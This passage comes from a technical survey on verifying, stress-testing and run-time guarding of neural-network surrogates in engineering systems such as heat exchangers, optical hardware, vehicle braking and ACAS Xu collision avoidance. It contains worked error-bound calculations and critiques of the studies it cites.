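The error bounds grow quickly with the number of inputs. If an engineer runs 1,000 experiments over ten inputs, each with a range of length 1, some point of the domain lies at least 0.25 from the nearest experiment in the maximum norm, no matter where the experiments are placed. With $L = 5$, the error bound at that point is at least 2.5.

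Ataei and colleagues tighten the bound by assuming more about $f$ and designing the network to match. Their surrogate passes each input through a small network with an enforced Lipschitz constant, adds up the results and feeds them into splines, which are curves made of polynomial pieces joined at some of the data points. Splines have classical error formulas based on higher derivatives. If straight lines join exact data points 0.1 apart and the second derivative is at most 10, the error midway is at most $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 \times 0.05^2 = 0.0125$, compared with 0.5 under the general bound with $L = 5$.

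The guarantee depends on the assumed constants, which data can refute but never confirm. If two measurements differ by more than $L$ and the noise allow, $L$ is too small, but even a thousand measurements consistent with $L$ don't rule out a steeper slope between them. The guarantee also depends on how a method divides the constant among the parts of a network. An earlier version of the spline method used rules of thumb for this, and the true value fell outside its supposedly worst-case bound up to 8.2% of the time. Engineers who cannot justify a constant on physical grounds can still use held-out measurements to bound how often the surrogate is wrong, provided that future inputs resemble the ones they tested.

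## The testing view: search for the failure set

Giraud's team could not prove any limit on line flows once a power-flow solver was placed between the surrogate and the grid, but they could still run the surrogate and solver together on any loads they chose. The testing view relies on such runs. Its supporters use a method called falsification, in which they use each result to choose the next input and try to make the system violate its requirement.

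A search needs only a system that runs and a score for how close each run came to failure. It can therefore treat a complete simulator, with a surrogate of any size inside it, as a black box. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) give two reasons for this approach in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation*: some systems are too complex for formal verification, and real-world tests may be dangerous during development.

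A failure is also unusually strong evidence. Anyone can rerun the input and see the same result, without trusting an operating distribution, a Lipschitz constant or a verifier. Engineers can trace the cause, repair it and keep the input as a test for later versions. A failure probability of 0.0004 doesn't show them what to repair, and a verifier's "unknown" doesn't establish that anything is wrong.

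Directed search can find failures that are too rare for random testing to find. Suppose a surrogate has ten independent inputs, each uniform on $[0,1]$, and breaks its error limit only when all ten exceed 0.9. Random testing would need about ten billion runs to find one failure. If the error grows with every input, a search that raises one input at a time and keeps each change that increases the error finds one in about ten runs.

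The usual objection is that a search comes with no guarantee. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a workshop that US National Science Foundation grant holders attended that year, also lists the lack of adequate coverage measures among the problems of testing. Without such a measure, engineers cannot say how much of the space of possible failures they have examined.

### What varies, and what counts as a failure

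In the simplest failure set, each point is one input, such as a combination of loads on a grid. With sensor errors, each point pairs the plant's true state with the false reading of it. The surrogate's output may be correct for the reading and still mislead the operator, so the engineer has to decide whether to compare it with the true response to the reading or to the plant's true state.

Hardware tolerances create a different kind of failure set, in which each point is a device with particular settings. A surrogate that runs on analogue or optical hardware computes a slightly different function on every device, and each device keeps its settings for years. If one device in 10,000 is bad, its owner gets bad outputs all the time, while the other owners get none.

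The largest sets contain whole trajectories, each made up of a starting state and every disturbance that follows. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* points out that searching for a sequence of disturbances is much harder than searching for a single one. Five noisy readings at each of 50 time steps give 250 quantities to choose. A talk at JuliaCon (2025), a conference on the Julia programming language, gave the example of two aircraft on a collision course, where a series of observation errors can lead the avoidance controller into a collision.

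Every failure set also depends on the tolerance $\tau$. Raising $\tau$ can only shrink the set $F_\tau$, leaving the more severe failures. Two surrogates can have the same failure probability at $\tau = 1$ even if the error of one never exceeds 1.1 and the error of the other reaches 5, so a useful search reports how severe the failures are as well as whether it found any.

Changing the requirement can change the failure set completely. For the braking-distance surrogate, a search guided by absolute error might use all its runs on large but harmless over-estimates. If the requirement is that the surrogate never under-estimates, the ordinary network fails on more than half of its inputs, and most of these under-estimates may be too small to matter. For the search to be of much use, the engineer has to score each run by the quantity that matters, here the size of the under-estimate.

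### Ways to search

Gradient search needs a system that engineers can differentiate. Let $J(x)$ be the severity of the result at input $x$. A common version moves every input by a fixed step $\eta$ in the direction that increases $J$, then returns any input that has left the domain $D$ to its edge:

$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}_D\big(x_k + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla J(x_k)\big).$$

Whether a gradient search finds the maximum of the tent-shaped function $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ depends on where it starts. From $x=0.2$ it climbs to the peak at $x=0.5$, but from $x=-0.5$ it never moves because the slope there is zero. Testers therefore use many starting points.

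Evolutionary search uses only the results of runs. It keeps a population of candidate inputs, combines them to make new ones, and replaces a candidate whenever a new one scores higher. It usually takes more runs than gradient-based search, but it works with solvers, lookup tables and proprietary code that provide no gradient.

Neither evolutionary search nor gradient search is always better. Roy and colleagues tried both on four surrogates in a heat-exchanger study. For one surrogate, which builds its output from 32 fixed patterns per field, evolutionary search moved the prediction by more than 30% in 34% of cases, and gradient search did so in at most 6%. For another, when the search could change ten inputs, gradient search succeeded in 82% of cases and evolutionary search in 66%.

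For trajectories, testers often want the most likely failure, because a collision that requires an absurd run of sensor errors is of little interest. If the disturbances $x_t$ are independent with density $p$, the problem is

$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t)\quad\text{subject to the trajectory ending in failure.}$$

Suppose the sensor noise is normal and two sequences of ten readings both cause a collision. The first has one error of five standard deviations and nine perfect readings, and the second has ten errors of one standard deviation. The squared errors add up to 25 in the first and 10 in the second, so the second sequence is $e^{7.5}$, or about 1,800, times as likely. An engineer who tested only large single faults would miss the more likely failure.

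Adaptive stress testing solves this problem with reinforcement learning. A program chooses the disturbance at every time step and receives a reward for causing a failure or coming close to one, and a penalty for unlikely disturbances. Over many simulated runs, it learns which sequences of disturbances cause failures. Ritchie Lee of NASA's Ames Research Center originally developed the approach, as Moss acknowledges in his master's thesis.

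### How large is the failure set?

Finding a failure does not show how often it will happen. Corso and colleagues treat estimating the failure probability as a separate task that is important for certification. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, groups this estimation with falsification as failure analysis based on sampling.

Importance sampling draws test inputs from a distribution $q$ that favours suspected failures, then gives each failure a weight that corrects for the bias:

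$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[x_i\in F]\,\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)},\qquad x_i\sim q.$$

Here $P$ and $q$ are densities and $F$ is the failure set. Suppose a search has located the bad interval in the spike example, which is 0.0001 wide. The tester draws half the inputs from a window of width 0.001 around it and half from the whole range. About 5% of the tests fail, and each failure has a weight of about 1/500. With 1,000 tests, the standard error is about 14% of the true failure probability. Plain random testing would need roughly 530,000 tests to match that accuracy.

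The window in this example is ten times as wide as the interval. *An Introduction to Rare Event Simulation and Importance Sampling* says more generally that approximate knowledge of the most likely failures is often enough, because the sampling takes nearby points into account. Testers can also improve $q$ as they go. Gietelink, De Schutter and Verhaegen (2006), in *Adaptive importance sampling for probabilistic validation of advanced driver assistance systems*, fit the sampling distribution for each round to the results of the previous one. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, fit a probabilistic model to the runs so far and use it to predict where further failures lie. This reduces the number of runs needed, which helps when each simulation takes a lot of computation.

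The estimate can be badly wrong if the search missed some failures. Suppose it missed a second bad interval of the same width, so that the true failure probability is 0.0002. About 500 of the tests are spread across the whole range, and there is a 95% chance that all of them miss the second interval. The estimate is then about 0.0001, half the true value, with a small standard error that makes it look reliable. In most of the remaining cases, a single hit raises the estimate to about 0.0021, ten times too high. The errors cancel out over many repetitions, but a tester normally runs the procedure only once.

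Multilevel splitting does not require a known failure to start from. It breaks a small probability into a product of larger ones, using a severity score $S$ and rising levels $s_1 < s_2 < \dots < s_m$, the last of which is the limit:

$$p = P(S>s_1)\,P(S>s_2\mid S>s_1)\cdots P(S>s_m\mid S>s_{m-1}).$$

The tester runs a batch of random inputs, keeps the most severe tenth, generates new inputs near them that are at least as severe as the least severe one kept, and repeats. Six stages are enough to estimate a failure probability of one in a million. With 1,000 inputs per stage, the standard error is at best about 23% of the estimate, and plain sampling would need over 18 million runs to match that. But the method works only if severity rises as inputs get closer to failure. In the spike example, the error is 0.01 everywhere outside the bad interval, so there is no most severe tenth to keep.

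Engineers who have the network's weights can calculate the failure set instead of sampling it. The failure set is the preimage of the forbidden outputs, meaning all the inputs that produce one. For the earlier tent-shaped function on $[-1,1]$, with a limit of 0.4, the output is zero on the left half. On the right half, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ equals $x$, so the output is $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ is at least 0 and at least $2x-1$, the output is at most $x$ and at most $1-x$. It can exceed 0.4 only where $x$ and $1-x$ both do, so every failure lies between 0.4 and 0.6. In this case the region is exact, because every input strictly between those values fails, and under a uniform distribution the failure probability is 0.1.

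In larger networks, upper bounds of this kind give an outer region that contains every failure, while lower bounds give an inner region where every input fails. The failure probability lies between the probabilities of the two regions. Counting methods do something similar. They use branch and bound to sort boxes of inputs into safe, failing and undecided groups, then add up the probability of each group. Mathiesen's team in effect counted the safe boxes when they certified 99.03% of a domain.

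The preimage and counting methods work even for a failure probability of $10^{-13}$, which no sampling could confirm. But exact counting is at least as hard as verification, because a count of zero would prove that no failure exists. The methods therefore face the same limits on network size and number of inputs as verification, and they do not extend to the large simulators that make search attractive.

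### A heat exchanger with altered readings

Roy and colleagues applied evolutionary search to four surrogates of the heat exchanger with 102 inputs. The networks had different designs but almost the same accuracy, with average errors of 1.3% to 1.5% on 310 test cases. The team ran four searches for each surrogate and test case, allowing changes to at most one, three, five or ten inputs, for a total of 4,960 searches. Each new value had to lie within one standard deviation of that input's mean, well inside the operating range.

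Changing one input moved the prediction by more than 10% in 87% to 100% of the test cases, depending on the network. It moved the prediction by more than 20% in 52% to 71% of cases, by more than 30% in 9% to 25%, and by more than 40% in none. Changing three inputs moved S-DeepONet's prediction by more than 40% in 78% of cases, but never moved the other three networks' predictions that far. The largest changes in any search were between 37% and 63%.

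Random changes to three inputs within the same bounds moved S-DeepONet's prediction by more than 30% in only 1.0% of cases, compared with 94.5% for the search. The random figure did not exceed 8.7% in any setting. But the random test used only 50 attempts per case, while the search with three inputs could use up to 18,000, so the number of attempts may explain part of the difference.

A more serious problem is what the study measured. Roy and colleagues call these figures errors, but their formula compares the prediction for the changed input $x'$ with the same network's prediction for the original input $x$:

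$$\frac{\|\hat f(x')-\hat f(x)\|}{\|\hat f(x)\|}.$$

The score does not include the true response $f(x')$. Even an exact surrogate would score above zero, because changing a heat exchanger's inlet velocity changes its flow. The paper's theorem also shows that a surrogate that closely matches the true system and its slopes inherits the system's sensitivity. The 37% to 63% therefore measures how far a false reading can move the prediction, and the surrogate's error at the input it received could be much smaller.

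For three of the networks, every successful change to a single input altered the inlet velocity or the inlet temperature. Raising the velocity from 4.0 to 4.77 metres per second, the largest rise the study allowed, would increase pressure losses by about 19% in laminar flow and by about 42% in fully turbulent flow. Much of the shift in the outputs could therefore be physically correct. Every successful single-input change also left the outputs within three standard deviations of the usual ones, as expected if the network were predicting a different but ordinary operating condition.

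For S-DeepONet, by contrast, about half of the successful three-input changes altered only heat-flux readings, and these moved the prediction by 43% on average. Changing three of the 100 readings can alter the total heat in an average profile by less than 5%, so the true flow should change little, and most of this shift is probably real error. The likely cause is the training data, in which every heat-flux profile was the same half-sine wave, scaled up or down. Roy and colleagues write that the altered inputs stay within the convex hull of the training data (the set of all weighted averages of the training inputs). That is true of each reading separately, but any weighted average of the training profiles is also a half-sine wave, and a profile with a few altered points is not, so the training data contained no such profiles.

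Running the simulator on the altered inputs would show how much of each shift is error. At 45 to 90 minutes per simulation, the 40 worst cases would take 30 to 60 hours.

A false reading that moves the predicted field by a third is dangerous for an operator whichever explanation is right, but the remedy depends on the explanation. Better training can correct the surrogate's own error but cannot remove its need for correct readings.

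### Thirty-two tolerances

In a later study from the same group, *Targeted Search Shows That Random-Device Testing Underestimates Worst-Case Error*, Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026) measured error against the true fields and gave random testing as many attempts as the search. They varied the hardware instead of the inputs, simulating a neural operator that does part of its computation with light. In each of four layers, a lens separates a pattern of light into spatial frequencies, a programmable mask weights them, and another lens recombines them. Real devices never match the design exactly. The mask may sit a fraction of a pixel off, the lens may be slightly out of focus, and neighbouring pixels may blur into each other. Each layer has eight such deviations, so a device has 32 tolerances.

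The team trained 120 networks, using six training methods five times each on four problems, including the heat exchanger. For each network, they drew 1,000 devices uniformly from within the tolerances and also searched for the worst device with gradient, evolutionary and other methods. They chose the searched device using 64 test cases, then measured its error on the rest. They chose the worst random device using those remaining cases directly, which favours random testing. The searched device still had a larger error in all 120 networks, by a factor of 1.06 to 2.71, with a median of 1.63.

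A rough calculation suggests why more random devices would not help much. Suppose that $D$ tolerances each add an independent amount between $-a$ and $a$ to the error. The worst device then adds $Da$. The sum has a standard deviation of $a\sqrt{D/3}$, and the largest of $N$ random sums lies about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations above the mean. The worst device's excess over the mean error is therefore larger than the worst random device's excess by a factor of

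$$\frac{Da}{a\sqrt{D/3}\,\sqrt{2\ln N}} = \sqrt{\frac{3D}{2\ln N}}.$$

With 32 tolerances, the factor is 2.6 for 1,000 devices and 2.0 for 100,000. By this formula, it would fall to 1 only at about $7\times10^{20}$ devices. The calculation is meant only as intuition, and the actual factor was larger in several networks.

Control experiments support this result. When the team gave random testing the same budget as the search, 16,256 devices, on 24 of the networks, the search still found errors 1.21 to 2.26 times as large as those from random testing. For four networks they drew 100,000 random devices, and none had an error as large as the one the search found. A better low-compute test was to sample only the corners of the tolerance range, where every deviation is at one of its limits. This came within 10% of the search's error in eight of the 24 networks, but for four heat-exchanger networks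 the search's error was 1.5 to 1.9 times as large.

The gap also remained with a more detailed device model and with tighter or looser tolerances. Small random manufacturing errors, which the main comparison held fixed, mattered more. When the team redrew these errors 20 times, in 116 of the 120 networks the searched settings were worse on average than the worst of 200 random devices. In the other four, the errors affected accuracy about as much as the tolerances did.

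When the team widened the tolerances from a quarter to twice their normal size, the average error rose by at most 75%, while the largest error found rose 2.6- to 8.1-fold. An engineer who judged the tolerances by average error would have underestimated how much widening them increased the largest error.

For many networks trained with varied devices, the worst device found had the least blur between pixels and almost perfect alignment, but the lowest contrast. A tester who tried only badly degraded devices would have missed it. The networks may have adapted to the blur present in training, though the team did not test this.

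### When the requirement is a single quantity

Plant engineers rarely act on the average error of a whole field, so for the heat exchanger the team also looked at the mean pressure and the typical speed of the flow across the tube. In six of 30 networks, the device with the largest field error had a smaller error in mean pressure than the worst random device. The team therefore repeated the search for each quantity. These searches found a device worse than all 1,000 random ones in all 39 heat-exchanger networks, nine of which used the more detailed device model.

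The searched errors were therefore also above the 95/95 limit from the first 59 random devices, but that rule allows some devices to exceed the limit. The cases with a fixed threshold are more informative. For 11 networks, none of the 1,000 random devices had an error in mean pressure above 1%, but the search found one that did. For five other networks, the 95/95 limit was between 4.5% and 4.9%, just below a 5% threshold, and the search found devices with errors of 6.4% to 6.9%. Up to 0.8% of the random devices for these five networks also exceeded 5%, so a longer random test would have been enough to show the problem.

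The thresholds are illustrative, and a pressure error slightly above 1% might not matter in a real plant. Nobody has built the devices, and the tolerances are typical values, not measurements from real hardware. For each network, fewer than 0.37% of uniformly drawn devices are as bad as the one found by search, at the 95% confidence level, but devices from a factory would not be uniformly distributed. For example, layers with the same type of modulator would share its blur and contrast, the two properties that the worst devices had in common across layers.

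### Retraining on the failures

Since a search returns actual failures, engineers can train on them. In the hardware study, Roy and colleagues took networks already trained on random devices and trained them further in several ways. One method used a random device for half of the training batches and a device found by a short gradient search for the other half. This method gave the lowest searched error of the six training methods in all 20 combinations of problem and training run. It reduced that error by an average of 13% to 44%, depending on the problem, compared with further training on random devices alone.

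A network trained against one kind of search may learn to resist only that kind. To check for this, the team tested the retrained networks with several search methods that were not used in training, and they also had the lowest errors under those methods in all 20 combinations. Their average error on a perfectly built device was lower than that of networks trained on varied devices by other methods. Part of the gain may come from extra computation, because each batch with a searched device took two additional forward and backward passes.

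Retraining reduced the problem but did not remove it. For the retrained heat-exchanger networks, the error on the device found by the search was still more than twice the largest error on 200 random devices. The old search results also don't apply to a retrained network, so the engineers have to search again.

### Bounds from below and above

Search, proof and sampling measure different things, so their results can all be right even when the numbers are far apart. If $x_s$ is the worst input or device that a search has found, and $U$ is a proved upper bound, then

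$$e(x_s) \le e_{\max} \le U.$$

Sampling bounds the probability of exceeding a threshold but does not bound $e_{\max}$. If $e(x_s)$ is above the permitted error, the surrogate has failed a worst-case requirement and engineers can stop trying to prove it. If $U$ is below the permitted error, the surrogate meets the requirement and they can stop searching. When the permitted error lies between the two, they can search harder, tighten the proof, or argue that any failures are rare enough to accept.

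The two bounds sometimes meet, as in the exact optimisation by Venzke's team, but in the hardware study they stayed very far apart. That study's team tried to prove an upper bound for two networks on one of the flow problems, using ten test inputs for each. They followed the effect of the tolerances through the network as a polynomial with a guaranteed range for the remainder. With the tolerances shrunk to 0.5% of their normal size, the bound was at most 9% above the largest error found. At 1% it was more than twice that error, and at full size at least 600 million times as large. A bound this loose cannot show whether the worst device is slightly worse than the worst one found or much worse.

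### What an unsuccessful search is worth

When random tests on inputs drawn independently from the operating distribution find no failures, they give an upper bound on the failure probability. A directed search that finds no failures gives no such bound, even after a million runs, because it does not draw its inputs this way. The value of its result depends on how likely the search was to find a failure if one existed.

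Suppose engineers think it equally likely that a serious failure exists or does not. If the search would find nine out of ten such failures, an unsuccessful search reduces the chance that one exists from 50% to

$$\frac{0.5\times0.1}{0.5\times0.1+0.5}\approx 9\%.$$

If the search would find only two in ten, the chance falls to 44%. Repeating the same search adds little, since it will probably miss the same failures.

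Engineers can estimate the detection rate by planting known faults in the surrogate and counting how many the search finds, although real failures may be harder to find than planted ones. They can also compare the search with exact optimisation on a version small enough to solve, or run several unrelated methods and check whether they find the same worst case. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the search has probably not reached the worst case. In the hardware study, two evolutionary methods were still finding worse devices at the end, so even the largest errors it found may be well below the true worst case.

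## The run-time view: check or override the surrogate while it runs

A surrogate may still have failures that a search didn't find, so engineers who take the run-time view design the system to stay safe even if the surrogate fails. They leave the surrogate uncertified and certify a simpler component that can override any of its outputs.

Run-time checking is attractive mainly because its safety argument does not depend on the surrogate's accuracy. The argument therefore still holds after retraining, which would invalidate a proof or a statistical bound. It also covers networks too large to verify, error spikes that every search has missed, and commands that are wrong for reasons nobody foresaw. The component that overrides the surrogate can be a braking rule, a linear controller or a piece of the original table, all of which engineers know how to certify.

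### A backup controller and a switch

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, in which a verified backup controller overrides unsafe actions of an unverified one. Designers first work out which states are recoverable, meaning that the backup controller can keep the plant within its limits from there. A switch then lets the surrogate act only while the plant is sure to be in a recoverable state at the next check.

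For example, a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle. The backup controller brakes at 5 m/s², so it needs 40 metres to stop. The surrogate can accelerate the car at up to 2 m/s², and the switch checks the distance every 0.1 seconds. In the worst case, the car covers 2.0 metres before the next check and reaches 20.2 m/s, from which it needs 40.8 metres to stop. The switch must therefore hand over to the backup controller when the distance falls below 42.8 metres, whichever surrogate is running.

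If the switch works with readings half a second old, it has to allow for 0.6 seconds of full acceleration, which raises the switching threshold to 57.3 metres. Engineers can deal with a known delay by switching earlier, but the surrogate then controls the car in fewer situations. An unexpected delay can leave the car too close to stop.

### Correcting the command

A safety filter changes the surrogate's command only as much as necessary, instead of replacing it entirely. Many filters use a control barrier function, a function $B$ of the plant's state that is negative in every unsafe state. The filter permits a command only if

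$$\dot B + \alpha B \ge 0,$$

where $\dot B$ is the rate at which $B$ changes under that command and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The closer $B$ gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so a plant that starts with $B \ge 0$ never reaches a state with $B < 0$.

For the car, $B$ can be the distance $d$ minus the stopping distance at speed $v$, which gives $B = d - v^2/10$. With $\alpha = 1$ per second, the condition limits the acceleration $u$ to

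$$u \le \frac{5B}{v} - 5.$$

At 20 m/s and 50 metres from the obstacle, $B = 10$ and the acceleration limit is −2.5 m/s². If the surrogate commands a constant speed, the filter brakes at 2.5 m/s². If the surrogate already brakes at 4 m/s², the filter changes nothing. Beyond 68 metres at the same speed, the filter allows even full acceleration. The filter therefore intervenes earlier than the Simplex switch, but more gently.

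The filter is a projection: it chooses the permitted command nearest to the surrogate's. Engineers can also project the outputs of optimisation surrogates. Suppose two generators, each limited to 60 MW, must supply 100 MW, and the surrogate proposes 65 and 35. Clamping the first to its limit leaves the grid 5 MW short, whereas projection gives the nearest feasible point, 60 and 40. If the feasible set is convex, projection never moves the proposal further from the true optimum. If the optimum here is 55 and 45, projection halves the proposal's distance from it.

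Projection guarantees only that the result satisfies the limits that define the feasible set, so a poor proposal can still lead to an expensive operating point. Projection also has to be fast, but the feasible set for the full alternating-current equations is not convex, and finding the feasible point nearest the proposal can be as hard as the optimisation problem that the surrogate was meant to avoid.

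### States with no way back

A command can be within its limits even when the plant can no longer be kept safe. At 20 m/s and 30 metres from the obstacle, for example, no command that the brakes can carry out will prevent a collision. A valid barrier function excludes such states in advance. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) state in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* that at least one available command must satisfy the filter's condition wherever $B \ge 0$.

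Suppose the designer had wrongly assumed that the brakes can deliver 7 m/s². The barrier function would then be $d - v^2/14$, which is still positive at 30 metres. At that distance, the filter would command braking at 6.5 m/s², but the car can brake at only 5 m/s².

Supporters of the run-time view reply that engineers can prove the requirement before installation and start the plant in a recoverable state. For the car, the proof takes one line. For a complicated plant, engineers often train a neural network as the barrier function. Vertovec's team describes verifying this network as the main computational bottleneck, which worsens as the network and the number of state variables grow. They extend bound propagation to the network's slopes, which enter the condition through $\dot B$, and can verify larger networks than earlier methods based on satisfiability solvers. Run-time checking still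 requires a proof over all states, but the barrier function can be much simpler than the surrogate and does not change when engineers retrain the surrogate.

The proof also needs a model of the plant. Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, address this with a filter that learns its model's error during flight. They tested it on a 38-gram quadrotor flying a figure of eight between two obstacles in a 7.6 m/s wind. The filter updates the learned disturbance twice a second and a conformal bound on the remaining error ten times a second. It solves 100 times a second for a command that satisfies the condition for every disturbance within the bound.

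Their guarantee holds with a chosen probability and assumes that the dynamics and the trajectory are smooth. But the conformal bound covers only one prediction at a time. At 95% coverage and ten updates a second, the disturbance could exceed its bound once every two seconds on average. The 95% is therefore not the probability of a safe flight, although most misses would be harmless if the quadrotor is far from an obstacle.

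### Checking a barrier function in flight

Engineers can postpone part of the proof until the plant is running. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) argue that verifying a barrier function over the whole state space is mostly wasted effort, because the plant will visit only a tiny part of it. With 100 grid points per axis, a system with six state variables has $10^{12}$ points to check, but a single path through the same space has about 100.

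The plant's path isn't known in advance, so the monitor computes a region containing every state the plant could reach in the near future and verifies the barrier function there. If the check fails, the monitor issues a warning and can trigger a fallback. It needs no access to the controller, so the controller can be a surrogate of any size. The method was demonstrated on a simulated satellite rendezvous.

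Henzinger and colleagues derive how far ahead the monitor must look for its warning to arrive in time. Suppose the monitor reads the state every $\varepsilon$ seconds and the fallback needs $h$ seconds to act. A check that starts at time $t$ may not finish until $t + \varepsilon$, and the next result may not arrive until $t + 2\varepsilon$. The first check must therefore finish within $\varepsilon$ seconds and cover $2\varepsilon + h$ seconds, which is the time until the next result plus the time the fallback needs.

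For the car, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and about four seconds to stop, the monitor has a tenth of a second to verify the next 4.2 seconds. Without knowledge of the controller, it must allow for anything from immediate braking to full acceleration, so the car could travel between 40 and 102 metres in that time. A plant that takes longer to reach a safe state needs a longer forecast, which enlarges the region to verify and causes more false alarms. If a check overruns its time, the guarantee no longer holds. A true alarm means the barrier function is flawed and the plant is already in service, so the plant needs a fallback that does not depend on that function.

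### ACAS Xu with part of its table

A gate chooses between the surrogate and the reference function for each input. In ACAS Xu, the reference function is a table that is quick to read but too large to store in full, so a design can store only the parts that cover inputs where the network is unreliable.

The network needs such help. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the 45 small networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the table in 92% to 99% of states where its advisory is "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of states where it calls for a turn. A high overall agreement rate hides this because most states need no manoeuvre. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop and found the network compression unsafe.

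*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) combines the networks with a "safety net". The input space is divided into boxes whose corners are grid points of the table. A network passes in a box if every advisory it can give there is one that the table gives at some corner. DeepPoly, a fast bound-propagation tool, checks all the boxes first, and exact solvers such as Reluplex then try the ones it leaves undecided. The design stores the table entries for every box that still fails. In operation, a check module uses the table if the current state lies in a stored box and the network otherwise.

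This gate relies on a proof, so it cannot accept a wrong output just because the network assigns it high confidence. Its fallback is also fast because it is a table lookup.

The original tables need about 4 GB. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two best hybrid designs use 122 MB of networks with 162 kB of table, and 218 MB of networks with 39 kB of table. The networks agreed with the table in 95.4% and 95.8% of cases, respectively. The designs therefore reduce memory roughly 20- to 30-fold, and nearly all the remaining memory holds networks. The 122 MB figure is puzzling because one network of that design takes about 53 kB, which implies some 2,300 networks, whereas the earlier array had 45.

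The verified part of the input space was also small. Damour's team fixed both aircraft's speeds and considered only intruders at the same altitude, which left 304,000 of about 37 billion boxes. DeepPoly needed about 15 minutes per network design to check them, and the exact solvers needed 48 to 63 hours. At the same rate, the exact solvers would need more than 600 years to check the full space on the same equipment, although many computers could share the work. Damour and colleagues argue that the chosen speeds are usually the worst case, since decisions for slower aircraft are similar, but certification would require establishing this.

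Christensen's team avoids the solvers by running the network at every grid point and storing each wrong answer. They did this for two simplified open-source systems, one for horizontal manoeuvres with about 2.2 million grid points and one for vertical manoeuvres with about 36 million. In the best configurations, the networks reproduced at least 97% of the table entries. Together, a network and its stored errors were almost 1,000 times smaller than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones.

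This check covers only the grid points, while a real aircraft's state is nearly always between them. Rounding each state to the nearest grid point before running the network would ensure that the network receives only checked inputs. But the system would then behave exactly like the table and lose the smooth interpolation that Julian's team credited with preventing some near-collisions.

A network may be unnecessary if the goal is to match the tables exactly. Boniol and colleagues compressed the tables into binary decision diagrams, which reach an advisory through a series of yes-or-no tests on the state and store repeated parts only once. This shrank each of the five tables from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB without changing any advisory. But the diagrams keep only the best advisory and drop the scores, which the system needs to handle several intruders at once.

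Any design that falls back on the tables also inherits their faults. Boniol's team found that the tables violate four of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues had tested on the networks.

### When the fallback is too slow

In most other applications, the reference function is slow. Suppose the surrogate takes 1 ms and the solver 100 ms. A gate examines the surrogate's output and sends 5% of inputs to the solver. The mean time is

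$$1 + 0.05 \times 100 = 6 \text{ ms},$$

which is about 17 times faster than the solver alone. The worst case is 101 ms, slightly slower than the solver alone. If the gate decides before either model runs, the worst case is still 100 ms plus the time for the gate.

With a deadline of 50 ms, the loop runs 20 times a second and misses one deadline a second on average. The misses may come in bursts, like the bad commands in the spike example. They occur on inputs where the gate rejects the surrogate, leaving the controller without a trusted command. The solver can serve as a fallback under a hard deadline only if it meets the deadline itself. In that case, the surrogate saves energy or processor time but is not needed to meet the deadline.

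The usual solution is to choose a fallback that meets the deadline, even if it performs worse. For example, the car can brake without running a solver. A predictive controller can apply the next command from its last trusted plan while the solver works on a new one, provided its designers have shown that the old plan remains safe for that long.

Fast components can also take far longer at worst than on average. Boniol and colleagues timed ten million evaluations on a small embedded computer. The network took 0.51 ms on average but 16.4 ms at worst. The decision diagram averaged 0.007 ms but took up to 5.8 ms, almost 800 times as long. On a programmable chip dedicated to the task, the diagram never took more than 0.0022 ms. A measured maximum is only the longest time observed, so guaranteeing a hard deadline requires analysing the processor and the code.

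### Gates with a statistical guarantee

Proving agreement box by box is impractical for many surrogates, so some researchers calibrate the gate on data. In *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026) train a simple classifier to predict from the input alone whether the surrogate's error will exceed the slow model's by no more than a set tolerance. The gate sends an input to the surrogate if the classifier's score is above a threshold. They use about 300 held-out examples to compute a Clopper–Pearson bound for each candidate threshold on the share of inputs scoring above it that violate the tolerance, and choose the lowest threshold whose bound is within the limit.

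They tested the method on 35 tabular datasets, none from a control loop. The slow model was a random forest of 1,500 decision trees, and the surrogate was a single tree. In one setting, 34% of inputs were bad for the surrogate and the limit was 20%. The gate sent 24% of inputs to the surrogate and the rest to the slow model. With the times from the solver example, the mean time per input would be 76 ms, so a cautious gate can remove most of the benefit of a surrogate. In a more lenient setting, 18% of inputs were bad, which met the 20% limit without a gate.

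The claimed guarantee is that the share of bad inputs exceeds the limit with probability at most $\delta$. However, the search starts at the lowest threshold and continues past every failure until a threshold passes, so a bad gate has many chances to pass. Uddin and colleagues justify this by fixed-sequence testing, but that principle requires the search to stop at the first failure.

Suppose the classifier has no skill, slightly more than 20% of inputs are bad, so that every threshold breaks the limit, and $\delta$ is 10%. The bound has about an 8.5% chance of passing on all 300 examples and about an 8.6% chance of passing on the 11 with the highest scores. At least one of the two passes about 16% of the time, which is more than $\delta$, and the search tries many more thresholds. Dividing $\delta$ among the candidates, as Karg's team did for controllers, would restore the guarantee but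 send fewer inputs to the surrogate.

Even a repaired guarantee would allow one in five accepted inputs to be bad. It also requires future inputs to resemble the calibration data, which a closed loop does not ensure.

### Gates that trust the surrogate's own confidence

Some gates estimate the surrogate's uncertainty, for example by using a predicted error or by comparing several networks trained on the same data. This takes little extra computation, but the networks may make the same errors. In the heat-exchanger study by Roy's team, a three-standard-deviation check for unusual outputs would have missed every successful single-input change.

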